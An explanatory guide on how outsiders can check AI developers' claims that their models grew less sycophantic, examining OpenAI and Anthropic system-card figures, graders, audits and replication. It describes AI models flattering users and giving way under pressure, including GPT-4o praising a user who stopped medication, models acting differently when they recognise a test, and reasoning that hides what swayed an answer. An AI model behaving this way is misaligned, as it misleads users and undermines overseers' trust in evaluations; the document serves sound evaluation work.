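# Checking AI developers' claims that their models have become less sycophantic

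## Sycophancy, system cards and what it means to verify a claim

Sycophancy in an AI model means telling users what they want to hear, through undue praise, agreement or backing down, instead of what is true or useful to them. AI developers train their models to avoid it, test for it, and publish figures to support claims that a new model is less sycophantic than the last. They run these tests themselves, often on prompts that nobody outside the company has seen. Anyone who relies on these figures to buy, regulate or write about a model has to work out what the company measured and how much of it an outsider could confirm.

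### What the word covers

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has boiled jars of plain green beans for ten minutes and asks whether they will keep on a shelf all winter. The model correctly replies that boiling does not kill botulism spores and that she needs a pressure canner. She answers that her grandmother always did it this way and nobody fell ill. The model then apologises, praises the family tradition and agrees that ten minutes is plenty. It changed its answer after she showed that she disliked it, even though she had offered no new fact about the spores.

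With small changes, the story would no longer fit the definition. If she had explained that the jars held beans in strong vinegar, the model would have had good reason to change its advice, because acid keeps the bacterium from growing. If the model had said something kind about the grandmother but kept its warning, that would have been tact. Published tests do not always separate such cases from sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026), which introduces a test for longer conversations, examined 40 responses flagged by an older test, SycEval, and found that nine were valid corrections. Another test, ELEPHANT, counts appropriate warmth as sycophancy, so a model can improve its score by becoming colder.

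Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, trace the word "sycophancy" to ancient Athens and its rules on exporting figs, where "sycophant" came to mean someone who made false accusations for personal gain. That sense assumes a motive, which a test of a model's text cannot observe. In the AI literature they found five ways of measuring sycophancy and no shared definition. Some researchers give the user a persona and check whether the model's answers shift towards it, while others ask the model "Are you sure?" None of the studies in the review measured how people perceive the behaviour, and Batzner and colleagues would prefer that studies that don't measure this use a narrower term, such as "agreeableness bias".

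These differences affect what a published figure can mean. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) runs three existing tests. SycEval measures whether the model changes its answers to mathematical and medical questions when they are disputed. An opinion test measures whether the model sides with beliefs the user has stated. ELEPHANT uses moral dilemmas from an online forum and measures, among other things, how often the model absolves a poster whom the forum's members blamed. A developer could truthfully report less sycophancy on the opinion test even if its model still gave way when users disputed its medical answers.

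### What a system card reports

A system card, which some developers call a "model card", is a report published with a model that describes how the developer tested it and what the results were. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers requests for forbidden content, attempts to trick the model past its safeguards, factual errors and deception, among other topics. Sycophancy gets a few paragraphs and one small table, which shows large falls in sycophancy from the earlier model GPT-4o.

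The table mixes offline and online measurements. In an offline evaluation, the developer scores the model's responses to a test set, which is a fixed collection of prompts, conversations or scenarios, without involving live users. OpenAI's test set resembles real traffic and consists of messages that could draw out a bad response. An online measurement scores a sample of responses given to real users. OpenAI's came from early A/B tests, in which some users receive the new model and others the old one. Offline evaluation uses the same prompts for both models, so a difference in scores cannot come from a change in what users ask, but it detects only the kinds of flattery that those prompts provoke. Online measurement covers what users actually type, but outsiders cannot rerun OpenAI's because the conversations are private and the A/B test is over.

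Either way, a grader has to score each response for sycophancy. The grader is a person or, usually, an AI model, and the scores depend heavily on its instructions. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed its criteria in a 2026 study of people asking for personal guidance: whether Claude pushed back, kept its position under challenge, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. The passage describing these criteria, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduces on his weblog, reports sycophantic behaviour in 9 percent of conversations overall but 38 percent of those about spirituality. Because rates differ by topic, a change in the mix of topics can change the overall rate even when the model stays the same.

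The GPT-5 card gives readers less information for checking its claims about sycophancy. OpenAI compared its grader for factual errors with human judgement and found 75 percent agreement, but the section on sycophancy doesn't describe a grader or include a similar comparison.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Researchers had studied sycophancy for some years before a ChatGPT update brought it to public attention. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. Users soon began posting startlingly approving replies. In examples collected by Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), ChatGPT praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick and congratulated a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls. Late on Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing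 instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the update "overly flattering or agreeable" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer account published on 2 May, explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

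The new version then went through the usual review. Offline evaluations of areas such as mathematics, coding and personality "generally looked good". Safety evaluations concentrated on harm by malicious users rather than on models agreeing too readily with trusting users. In the A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some expert testers, staff who spend time talking with each candidate model in what the company calls "vibe checks", had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No part of the release process specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and launched, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

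Employees described a stronger warning to reporters. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users with over-the-top language and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The two accounts are hard to reconcile on how clear the warning was. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarises the investigation as a case of management putting engagement first. Neither account disputes that the measurements favoured release, which is the most important point for anyone checking a developer's claims. Employees recalled that users of the new version were more likely to come back every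 day.

Neither account accuses anyone of falsifying a number. The offline evaluations measured other qualities, and may have measured them correctly. The A/B test recorded whether users liked the responses, and since people tend to like flattery, a more sycophantic model could well have scored higher. A developer's internal figures can therefore miss sycophancy, or count it as success, even when they are reported accurately. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch. This would supply the missing test, but the test would detect only the forms of sycophancy that its designers thought to include.

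Outsiders had little chance of catching the problem before launch. OpenAI publishes system cards for big launches, and it expected this update to be too subtle to need an announcement. At the end of July 2025, Georgetown Law observed that the company had released no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification. The GPT-5 card appeared the following week with sycophancy scores. The press has repeated them on the company's word ever since, as the Hungarian PCWPlus article *Egy korszak véget ér* did in October 2026.

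### Reproduction, replication and audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. An outsider can try to verify a sycophancy figure at three levels, which require very different things from the developer. Reproduction means rerunning the developer's own test, with the same test set, grader and models, to see whether it gives the same number. Replication means testing the same claim with new prompts or a new grader, to see whether the conclusion holds. An audit means inspecting the developer's data and procedure. The distinction between reproduction and replication roughly follows the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), which uses "reproducibility" only for work with the original data and code.

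| | Reproduction | Replication | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The developer's full test set | The checker's own prompts or a public set | The test set and the record of how staff chose it |
| Grader | The same grader with the same instructions | Usually a different one | The developer's grader and any comparison with human judgement |
| Models | The exact new model and baseline that the developer scored | The new model and the baseline, in versions the checker can reach | Both models, with evidence of which version users received |
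| Settings | System prompt, sampling settings and number of runs, as in the original | The checker's choice, the same for both models | Logs of the original runs |
| Raw outputs | Useful for tracing a mismatch | The checker's own, open to others | The developer's responses and scores, including runs it did not publish |

A successful reproduction confirms that the developer's procedure yields the reported number. Trying to reproduce the number can also expose an arithmetic error, a mislabelled model or an unreported setting. But a successful reproduction does not show that the procedure measures sycophancy. Someone who reran OpenAI's offline evaluations in April 2025 would have got results that generally looked good.

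"The same number" must also allow for some variation, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) recommends repeated runs and a margin fixed in advance, for instance two standard deviations around the original mean. It also recommends reporting details such as the exact model version, the prompt, the sampling settings and the date of access. Even then, a mismatch may not mean that anyone misreported the result. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes an attempt to rerun fourteen public tests on three models and compare the results with the official records. For one test, no comparison was possible because a change in data-processing software had altered the order of the rows, so the same recipe selected different examples.

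Replication tests what most readers care about, whether the new model really is less sycophantic, and it requires only that the developer provide access to both models. That access can be lost, since developers change and retire commercial models. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) acknowledges that repeating a study on such models may fit neither of the standard definitions. A replication also cannot confirm or refute a particular percentage, because new prompts make a new test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites work in which a bare "are you sure?" reversed 46 percent of classifications, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. It also cites work in which the score changed substantially when the user's input was phrased as a question instead of an assertion. Two honest teams can therefore get different figures. For similar reasons, the National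 Academies treat replication as a matter of degree, and it makes sense to compare the direction and rough size of the fall.

Outside testers' claims can be as hard to check as developers' claims. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) criticizes a UNESCO and University College London report in which all 15 models abandoned a significant share of their correct answers on climate when challenged. The report names only two of the models and gives no results by model, so nobody can replicate the finding for any one of them.

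Only auditors can examine what a developer keeps private, such as the conversations behind an online measurement or the evaluations it ran but did not report. An audit in April 2025 might have uncovered the testers' objections. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits of leading developers. At the second level, auditors spend months rerunning a sample of internal evaluations and checking that the model they examine is the one released to the public. They could detect a developer picking its most favourable results, but they would still be assuming that the sample is representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. Even lighter scrutiny is uncommon. *The novelty exposed* (2026) looked at 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and found a third-party evaluation of any kind in eight of them.

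### The questions in order

A checker asks the same five questions at every level. Asking them in order saves work, because a vague answer to one makes the next hard to ask.

1. What does the developer claim? A score, a share of replies and a percentage fall are different statements, and a result for free users need not hold for paying ones.
2. What did the grader count as sycophancy? It might be undue praise, giving way on facts or siding with opinions, and a careless grader will add politeness and honest correction.
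3. On which prompts? Prompts that testers wrote to provoke flattery will produce a higher rate than a random sample of ordinary traffic, with no difference in the model.
4. Against which baseline? The GPT-4o of 26 April 2025 and the GPT-4o of 30 April were different models under one name, and any successor would look better beside the former.
5. On which model? The version that the developer scored may not be the one that its endpoint, the address through which outside programs send prompts, serves today.

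## Writing down exactly what each developer has claimed

Checking a sycophancy figure starts with copying it down along with everything the developer disclosed about it, because people tend to leave out the conditions when they repeat the number. OpenAI made two claims based on measurements with GPT-5 in August 2025. Anthropic made three in a December 2025 post on how its Claude models treat vulnerable users. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* added two more in April 2026. The table covers these seven claims and would need more rows for Google, xAI and later Claude models.

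| Claim | Score | Baseline | Prompts released | Grader released | Sample size | Error bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, offline evaluation (August 2025) | 0.052 for gpt-5-main, 0.040 for gpt-5-thinking | GPT-4o, at 0.145 | No | No | Not given | None |
| GPT-5, online measurement (August 2025) | 69% lower for free users, 75% lower for paid users; no rates | GPT-4o | No, private chats | No | Not given | None |
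| Claude 4.5 models, automated audit (December 2025) | 70–85% lower; no rates | Opus 4.1 | In part: a version of the audit tool is public | In part, with the same tool | Not given | None stated |
| Claude 4.5 models, public version of the audit (December 2025) | Better than all rivals tested; chart only | Other developers' leading models | Yes, with the tool | Yes, with the tool | Not given | None stated |
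| Claude 4.5 models, continuing older chats (December 2025) | Changed course in 10% (Opus), 16.5% (Sonnet) and 37% (Haiku) | None | No, private chats | No | Not given | None stated |
| Claude, real guidance chats (April 2026) | 9% overall, 25% on relationships, 38% on spirituality | None | No, private chats | Criteria summarised; Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded | 37,657 chats | None stated |
| Opus 4.7, continuing sycophantic chats (April 2026) | Half the baseline's rate on relationships; rates in a chart only | Opus 4.6 | No, private chats | As in the row above | Not given | Yes, in the chart |

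Only the GPT-5 offline evaluation has a printed score for both the new model and its baseline. The two April 2026 figures are the only ones with a sample size or error bars, and neither has both. The one test that outsiders can download has no printed score.

### OpenAI's figures for GPT-5

Readers can calculate the relative reduction from the offline scores. For gpt-5-main, the fast model that answers most questions in ChatGPT, the fall from 0.145 to 0.052 is 64 percent. For gpt-5-thinking, the slower reasoning model, the fall from 0.145 to 0.040 is 72 percent, although elsewhere in the card OpenAI compares that model with a different predecessor, o3. OpenAI summarized the gpt-5-main result as "nearly 3x better", which readers can derive from the scores but can't use to recover them.

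It is less clear what the scores measure. A score of 0.145 could mean that the grader flagged 14.5 percent of responses, or that responses averaged 0.145 on a severity scale from 0 to 1. In the second case, a model could halve its score by flattering just as often but more mildly. OpenAI says that during training it gave responses a score "reflecting the level of sycophancy" and rewarded the model accordingly, which sounds like a severity scale, but it doesn't say whether the offline evaluation used the same scoring.

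The card is also easy to copy incorrectly. The sentence that reports the offline result names gpt-5-main first and GPT-4o second, then gives their scores in the opposite order with the word "respectively", so a literal reader would conclude that GPT-5 was the more sycophantic model. The labels in the accompanying table show which score belongs to which model. However, the table lists the online results, -0.69 and -0.75, in the same column as 0.145 and 0.052, although the first two are changes relative to GPT-4o and the others are scores.

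Those online measurements show a fall in how often sycophancy appeared, but OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so the results don't show how many fewer sycophantic responses users received. A 69 percent fall could take the rate from 10 percent of responses to about 3 percent, or from 1 percent to about 0.3 percent. The 75 percent fall for paid users doesn't show that they get a less sycophantic model than free users do, because the two groups may have started from different rates. OpenAI called the online measurements preliminary and published none for gpt-5-thinking.

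OpenAI has given absolute rates from this kind of traffic for other behaviour. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5.2 four months later, puts deception by GPT-5.2 Thinking at 1.6 percent, based on large samples from A/B tests before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) claims 53 percent fewer serious flags for misaligned behaviour than the previous model, based on 34 flags against 73 on the same 54,218 coding tasks. Readers can use these counts to check the percentage, see how rare the behaviour was, and judge whether the difference might be luck, but they can't do any of this for the 69 percent figure.

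The missing sample size also matters for the offline scores. If those scores are shares of responses, the 0.145 would be uncertain by about seven percentage points in either direction with 100 prompts, and by about one and a half points with 2,000. Elsewhere in the GPT-5 card, OpenAI marks which differences in its tests for forbidden content are statistically significant and prints the exact grading prompts for one of its tests of factual accuracy, but the sycophancy section includes neither significance markings nor grading prompts.

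OpenAI later described this problem with online measurements. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) warned that early A/B results on users in mental distress had "wide error bars", because bad responses were extremely rare and the tests relatively small. Flattery is probably more common than bad responses to people in crisis, so the sycophancy figures may be steadier, but this is a guess without a count of responses.

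A faithful record of the offline claim would read roughly as follows: in August 2025, OpenAI scored gpt-5-main at 0.052 and an undated version of GPT-4o at 0.145, with lower being better, on an unpublished test whose size and unit it did not disclose. This is much narrower than "GPT-5 is 64 percent less sycophantic", and readers can accept it without trusting the test.

### Anthropic's figures for Claude

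Anthropic's best-known figure comes from what it calls an automated behavioural audit. One Claude model, the auditor, plays out a worrying scenario with the model under test over dozens of exchanges. A second model, the judge, grades the transcript, and staff spot-check its grades. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 each scored 70 to 85 percent lower on sycophancy and encouragement of users' delusions than the older Opus 4.1.

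The range covers six results, for three models on two measures, and the text doesn't match models to percentages. A score 70 percent below the baseline is 30 percent of it, and a score 85 percent below is 15 percent, so the worst of the six results could be twice the best. The chart shows relative performance, not absolute rates. Anthropic adds that it had previously considered Opus 4.1's sycophancy very low. If it was, a large percentage fall could still make little difference to most users.

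In the same post, Anthropic does report absolute results for long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It says Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 percent of scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 in 78 percent and Opus 4.1 in 56 percent, and its chart includes 95 percent confidence intervals. Its sycophancy figures lack this detail. Anthropic also mentions a simple sycophancy test of single responses but gives no result for it.

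Anthropic's second claim compares its models with other developers' models. It reported that the 4.5 models did better than all other leading models on the sycophancy evaluation in Petri, a publicly released version of its internal audit tool. It ran the comparison in November 2025, so the claim does not cover later models. Because Petri is a version of the internal tool and not the tool itself, a good Petri result would support the general claim but would not reproduce the 70 to 85 percent figure.

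The third result is much less favorable to the new models, and it belongs beside the first whenever someone quotes either. Anthropic took real conversations with older Claude models that users had shared through a feedback button, and had the new models continue them. With this method, called prefilling, the new model reads the older model's replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 10 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5 percent and Haiku 4.5 in 37 percent.

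Anthropic acknowledges that this leaves significant room for improvement and attributes the pattern to a trade-off with warmth. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and it reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5. This explanation is plausible, but the post includes no experiment that tests it.

Anthropic did not select conversations in which the older model had behaved badly, so some may have contained little to correct, and the 10 percent does not mean that Opus 4.5 flatters users nine times out of ten. The figures also don't show whether the new models improved, because Anthropic gives no sycophancy result for an older model. It does give one for the matching test on suicide and self-harm, where Opus 4.5 scored 91 percent and Opus 4.1 scored 36 percent. With a similar baseline, the sycophancy result could have confirmed or contradicted the audit.

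### A rate and a reduction in the April 2026 study

The study of personal guidance reports both a sycophancy rate in real conversations and a reduction between two models, which readers can easily confuse. To measure the rate, Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and used a classifier to find the 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged each for sycophancy, which gave rates of 9 percent overall and 25 percent for conversations about relationships.

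These figures are detailed enough for a reader to check them against each other. Relationships made up 12 percent of the conversations, so at a 25 percent rate they account for about a third of all the sycophantic ones. That fits Anthropic's statement that relationships were the largest source in absolute terms. The rates by behaviour fit less well. Anthropic reports sycophancy in 18 percent of conversations where the user pushed back and 9 percent of the rest. Users pushed back in 21 percent of relationship conversations and, on average, 15 percent in other areas. These rates imply an overall rate slightly above 10 percent, not 9. Rounding and the way Anthropic averaged across topics could explain the gap, which is too small to matter much. The GPT-5 figures are not detailed enough for this kind of check.

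With 37,657 conversations, chance alone would move the 9 percent figure by only about 0.3 percentage points either way, but grading mistakes could move it much further. Anthropic accepts that the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, may have miscategorised conversations, and Anthropic staff checked only a small subset by hand. The figure describes Claude as people used it that spring. Because it has no baseline and no breakdown by model, it isn't evidence that sycophancy has fallen.

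The reduction comes from a different test than the 25 percent figure, which describes ordinary use. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance when both were prefilled with conversations in which earlier Claude models had already behaved sycophantically. This test was deliberately hard and may have put Opus 4.6 at a disadvantage. Because it measures recovery from a bad start, its result can't be combined with the 25 percent figure to conclude that Opus 4.7 flatters people in one in eight relationship conversations.

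Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 on invented relationship conversations modelled on the ones where Claude gave in. It makes no claim about how much of the fall in the rate came from this training, because many things change between one model and the next and it trained no comparison model without the new data. A checker should therefore record the claim as a difference between two models, not as proof that the training worked.

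### OpenAI's cards after GPT-5

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to build sycophancy checks into its release process, and the GPT-5 card reported a sycophancy score with a baseline. The next card in the line, for GPT-5.1 in November 2025, has no sycophancy score. By then OpenAI had added two other tests to its standard set. The mental health test covers users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the emotional reliance test covers unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT.

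The next several system cards follow the same pattern, reporting both of the newer measurements but no sycophancy score. They are the GPT-5.2 card of December 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), both from March, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) from May. The evidence is thinner for the main GPT-5.5 model. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) shows no sycophancy heading in the safety chapter, but the card could still report a score under another name.

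The GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026 is far longer than any of these. It covers deception, obedience to restrictions, factual errors, mental health and emotional reliance, among other topics, and has appendices on two smaller models and a line of always-on agents. It contains no sycophancy score for GPT-6 Astra, the smaller models or the agents. Someone would also have to check the GPT-5.6 card and any card for GPT-6.2 Astra before concluding that OpenAI has stopped publishing the measurement.

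Neither of the newer measurements can substitute for the missing one. A model that calls a user's hopeless business plan brilliant is being sycophantic, even if the user is neither deluded nor attached to ChatGPT. A model could also be frank about the plan while encouraging the user to confide in it instead of in friends. The mental health measurement overlaps most with sycophancy, since agreeing with a delusion is sycophantic, but a good score on it covers only a small and unusual group of users.

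The closest thing to a sycophancy test in the later cards is OpenAI's check of whether an automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning can detect when an added detail has influenced the answer. In one set of health questions, called "Patient Opinion", the added detail is the patient's view, judging by the name. OpenAI reports that this addition shifted GPT-6 Astra's answers, while the reasoning gave "an independent-looking rationale". That resembles a model deferring to a patient and hiding the fact. But OpenAI scores how well the monitor did, and doesn't report how often the answers changed or whether they moved towards the patient's view.

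### What a reader loses when the series stops

The results for emotional reliance show how reporting the same measure for successive models can reveal a drop. The GPT-5.5 Instant card gives the share of messages that complied with OpenAI's policy for four models: 0.976 for GPT-5.1 Instant, 0.992 for GPT-5.2 Instant, 0.995 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.963 for GPT-5.5 Instant. The latest result is the lowest, so OpenAI had to address it. OpenAI said that the drop was not statistically significant and that it had seen no increase in bad responses during online tests. If sycophancy had risen by the same amount or much more over those months, the cards would not have shown it.

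OpenAI describes GPT-5.1 Instant as more conversational than the chat model before it, and GPT-5.3 Instant as using fewer unnecessary caveats. Users may well have welcomed both changes, but either could also have made the models more sycophantic. A sycophancy score would have shown readers whether that happened. The one published score also went out of date quickly. The GPT-5.1 card distinguishes an August 15 version of GPT-5 Instant from an October 3 version and reports different safety results for the two. The sycophancy score was published on August 7 and isn't labeled with either date.

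OpenAI's omission of sycophancy results from some system cards isn't evidence that sycophancy got worse. The company may have kept running the test without publishing the results, merged it into another evaluation, or dropped it after deciding that recent models all passed. But when OpenAI retires a test for that last reason, it often says so. The GPT-5 card says OpenAI will drop an older set of forbidden-content prompts because recent models score almost perfectly on it, and the GPT-6 Astra card gives the same reason for removing two tests. None of the cards that omit sycophancy explains why.

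Reporting sycophancy scores again would not by itself fill the gap, because tests change between system cards. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3 Instant scored 54.1 percent on HealthBench, its test of medical conversations. In May, after updating how it ran the test, it reported 47.9 percent for the same model, before any correction for the length of answers. If OpenAI announced a sycophancy score of 0.030 for its next model, readers could not safely compare it with the 0.052 from 2025 unless OpenAI also scored an older model again on the new test. OpenAI did this for emotional reliance. After replacing fixed conversations with simulated ones that respond to the model, it ran GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.2 Instant through the new version.

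Anthropic's December figures compare the 4.5 models with Opus 4.1 on an automated audit, and its April figure compares Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6 on prefilled conversations. Neither publication compares Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6, and the tests differ. The reductions therefore can't be combined, by taking 70 percent off and then half of what remains, to show that Opus 4.7 is at least 85 percent less sycophantic than Opus 4.1. Anthropic has not claimed that it is.

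## Checking what was counted as sycophancy and who graded it

Anthropic's published sycophancy figures come from several tests that do not all count the same things. Before comparing such figures, a checker needs to find out which replies the grader had to flag and how it turned them into a score. Grader mistakes and changes to the test between publications can also affect the comparison.

### Anthropic's definitions

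Anthropic's December 2025 post defined sycophancy broadly as telling people what they want to hear, and added that sycophantic models "tend to abandon correct positions under pressure". The post did not include the definition used by the judge in Anthropic's automated audit. The April 2026 guidance study looked instead for pushback, firmness, proportionate praise and frankness.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has a shorter definition: "Unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition". A separate measure, encouragement of user delusion, covers extreme cases in which the user is losing touch with reality. Anthropic repeated both definitions word for word in its September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, so comparisons between the two cards at least use the same definitions.

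Sycophancy has also become less prominent in the cards. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* has a section on it with two tests, one with set prompts and one with the automated auditor. The Opus 4.5 card has a section on sycophancy in response to prompts that users had provided. In the Opus 5 card, sycophancy has no heading and is one of eight measures in a section on misleading users.

The Opus 5 card has a separate test, MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), for whether a model will contradict facts it knows under pressure. The tester first establishes what the model believes, then checks whether it contradicts that belief when a user or system prompt pushes it to. Anthropic ran 904 public prompts and reported the results under honesty, so a reader searching only for "sycophancy" would miss them.

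The table applies the different published wordings to five invented replies. A judge with longer instructions might decide some cases differently.

| Reply | December 2025 post | April 2026 study | Audit in the Opus 5 card | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks for a cheerleader, and the model calls a weak poem a masterpiece | Counts | Counts: praise out of proportion | Doubtful: the user asked for praise | Not tested |
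| A user points out a typo, and the model fixes it and apologises for three paragraphs | Doubtful | Does not count | Counts: excessive contrition | Not tested |
| A user insists that a correct drug dose is wrong, and the model gives in | Counts | Counts: dropped its position | Probably counts as excessive agreement | Counts, if the model had earlier given the right dose |
| A company's system prompt tells the model to say the moon landing was faked, and it does | Only if the user wants to hear it | Does not clearly count | Doubtful: the company asked for it | Counts, if the model believes otherwise |
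| A user asks whether to lend money to an unreliable brother, and the model avoids answering | Doubtful | Counts: not frank | Does not count | Not tested |

If the judge reads "unprompted" strictly, it will excuse any flattery that a user requested, including praise that leads someone to submit a bad poem to magazines. The word "contrition" makes the definition broader. Anthropic staff who tried versions of Opus 5 before release complained of unprompted apologies and theatrical retractions. Those habits could raise a model's sycophancy score, although few users would call them flattery.

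### How the automated behavioural audit produces a score

The sycophancy scores in Anthropic's recent cards come from its automated behavioural audit. For Opus 5, Anthropic describes a procedure with five steps.

1. Anthropic starts with about 1,600 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. They range from attempts at misuse to routine conversations with simulated users.
2. An AI model called the investigator acts out each scenario with the model under test. It writes the system prompt, plays the user and invents the results of any tools. It can also insert replies that the tested model never wrote, or rewind and start again, so one session may contain dozens of conversations.
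3. Anthropic runs each scenario twice, which gives about 3,200 sessions for each model. It used two investigators, a Mythos model and a version of Opus 4.8 without safeguards.
4. Another model, the judge, reads each transcript and scores it on several dozen measures. The judge for Opus 5 was Claude Mythos 5. It scores every transcript on every measure, whatever the subject, unless the measure could not possibly apply.
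5. Anthropic averages each measure over all the sessions and plots the result with a 95 percent confidence interval. The highest possible score is 10.

The result therefore reflects both how often the model was sycophantic and how badly, and is not a percentage of replies. It is averaged over thousands of sessions, including many about weapons, fraud or computer security, where flattery would hardly come up. Anthropic warns that the values depend on the mix of scenarios and are "often difficult to interpret in absolute terms", and recommends using them mainly to compare models.

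A made-up example shows how the mix of sessions can change the average score. Suppose that the model has a reason to flatter in 200 of the 3,200 sessions and averages 5 in those, while all the others score 1, the lowest possible score. The overall average is 1.25. If Anthropic then adds 900 sessions about escaping from a sandbox, which also score 1, the average falls to about 1.20, so the model appears to have improved even though its behavior hasn't changed.

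A fair comparison therefore needs both models to face the same scenarios. Models within a single card appear to face the same ones, since Anthropic reports the same number of sessions for every model in a chart. The confidence intervals cover chance variation between sessions but not mistakes the judge makes consistently.

### Percentages on a scale that may not start at zero

The made-up example assumes that the scale starts at 1. Anthropic's account of the Opus 5 audit gives the maximum but not the minimum. The November 2026 card for Mythos 5.2 uses a scale from 1 to 10 for a different measure, where 1 means that the behaviour is absent. It is therefore plausible that the sycophancy scale also starts at 1, but a checker should ask what the minimum is before calculating any percentage.

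A reported percentage reduction can depend heavily on whether the scale's minimum score is subtracted first. If a model's average falls from 1.20 to 1.05 on a scale that starts at 1, the raw average has fallen by 12.5 percent. But only the part of the score above 1 represents sycophancy, and that part has fallen from 0.20 to 0.05, or by 75 percent. A developer could publish either percentage without misreporting anything. The larger one is more sensitive to rounding. With averages given to two decimal places, it could be anywhere from about 72 to 78 percent.

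This helps interpret the December claim that the Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 percent lower than Opus 4.1. On a scale starting at 1, a raw average can fall by 85 percent only if it starts at 6.7 or higher. Even a 70 percent fall requires a starting score above 3.3. Yet Anthropic says it had previously considered Opus 4.1's sycophancy very low. Either the scale started below 1, or Anthropic calculated the reduction differently, such as by measuring from the scale's minimum. Readers could tell which if Anthropic published the two averages and that minimum.

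### What simulated conversations can miss

Anthropic's investigators invent most of the conversations, which limits what an audit score can show about flattery in ordinary use. Anthropic says in the Mythos 5.1 card that simulated scenarios may not unfold as real ones would, that most sessions are in English, and that very long sessions get limited coverage. A model that becomes more agreeable over weeks of conversation, or flatters more in Korean than in English, could still get a good score.

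The tested model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites results from tools that read a model's internal states. In 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, these tools linked the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction.

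A model might hold back its praise when a simulated user seems to be fishing for it. Newer models might therefore score lower for sycophancy partly because they are better at spotting tests. This is speculation, because the figures cover all kinds of scenarios, and a model that recognised a test might flatter just as much. Anthropic could check by breaking down the judge's sycophancy scores by whether the model appeared to know it was being tested.

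### When the grader makes mistakes

Even with a clear definition, a grader will miss some sycophantic replies and flag some that are merely polite. These mistakes do not cancel out when a developer compares two models. Suppose a grader catches 80 percent of sycophantic replies and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. If the true rate falls from 10 percent to 5 percent, the developer will see the following:

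| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 5% |
| Sycophantic replies caught | 8% of all replies | 4% of all replies |
| Other replies wrongly flagged | 4.5% of all replies | 4.75% of all replies |
| Reported rate | 12.5% | 8.75% |

The reported reduction is 30 percent, although sycophancy has halved. Most of the shortfall comes from false alarms, which stay almost constant as sycophancy becomes rarer. Because of them, even a model that was never sycophantic would have a reported rate of 5 percent.

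A checker who knows the two error rates can correct for them. The true rate is the reported rate minus the false alarm rate, divided by the difference between the share of sycophantic replies caught and the false alarm rate. For the old model, that is (12.5 − 5) / 0.75, which gives the true rate of 10 percent.

This correction requires more than a single figure for agreement with human judges. The grader in the example would agree with perfectly accurate human judges on 93.5 percent of the old model's replies, but a grader that never flagged anything would still agree with them on 90 percent.

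The example also assumes that the grader is equally accurate for both models. If it caught 80 percent of the old model's sycophantic replies but only 60 percent of the new model's, perhaps because its flattery is subtler, the reported rate would fall from 12.5 percent to 10.5 percent even if the new model were just as sycophantic. A developer should therefore compare the grader's judgments with people's separately for each model.

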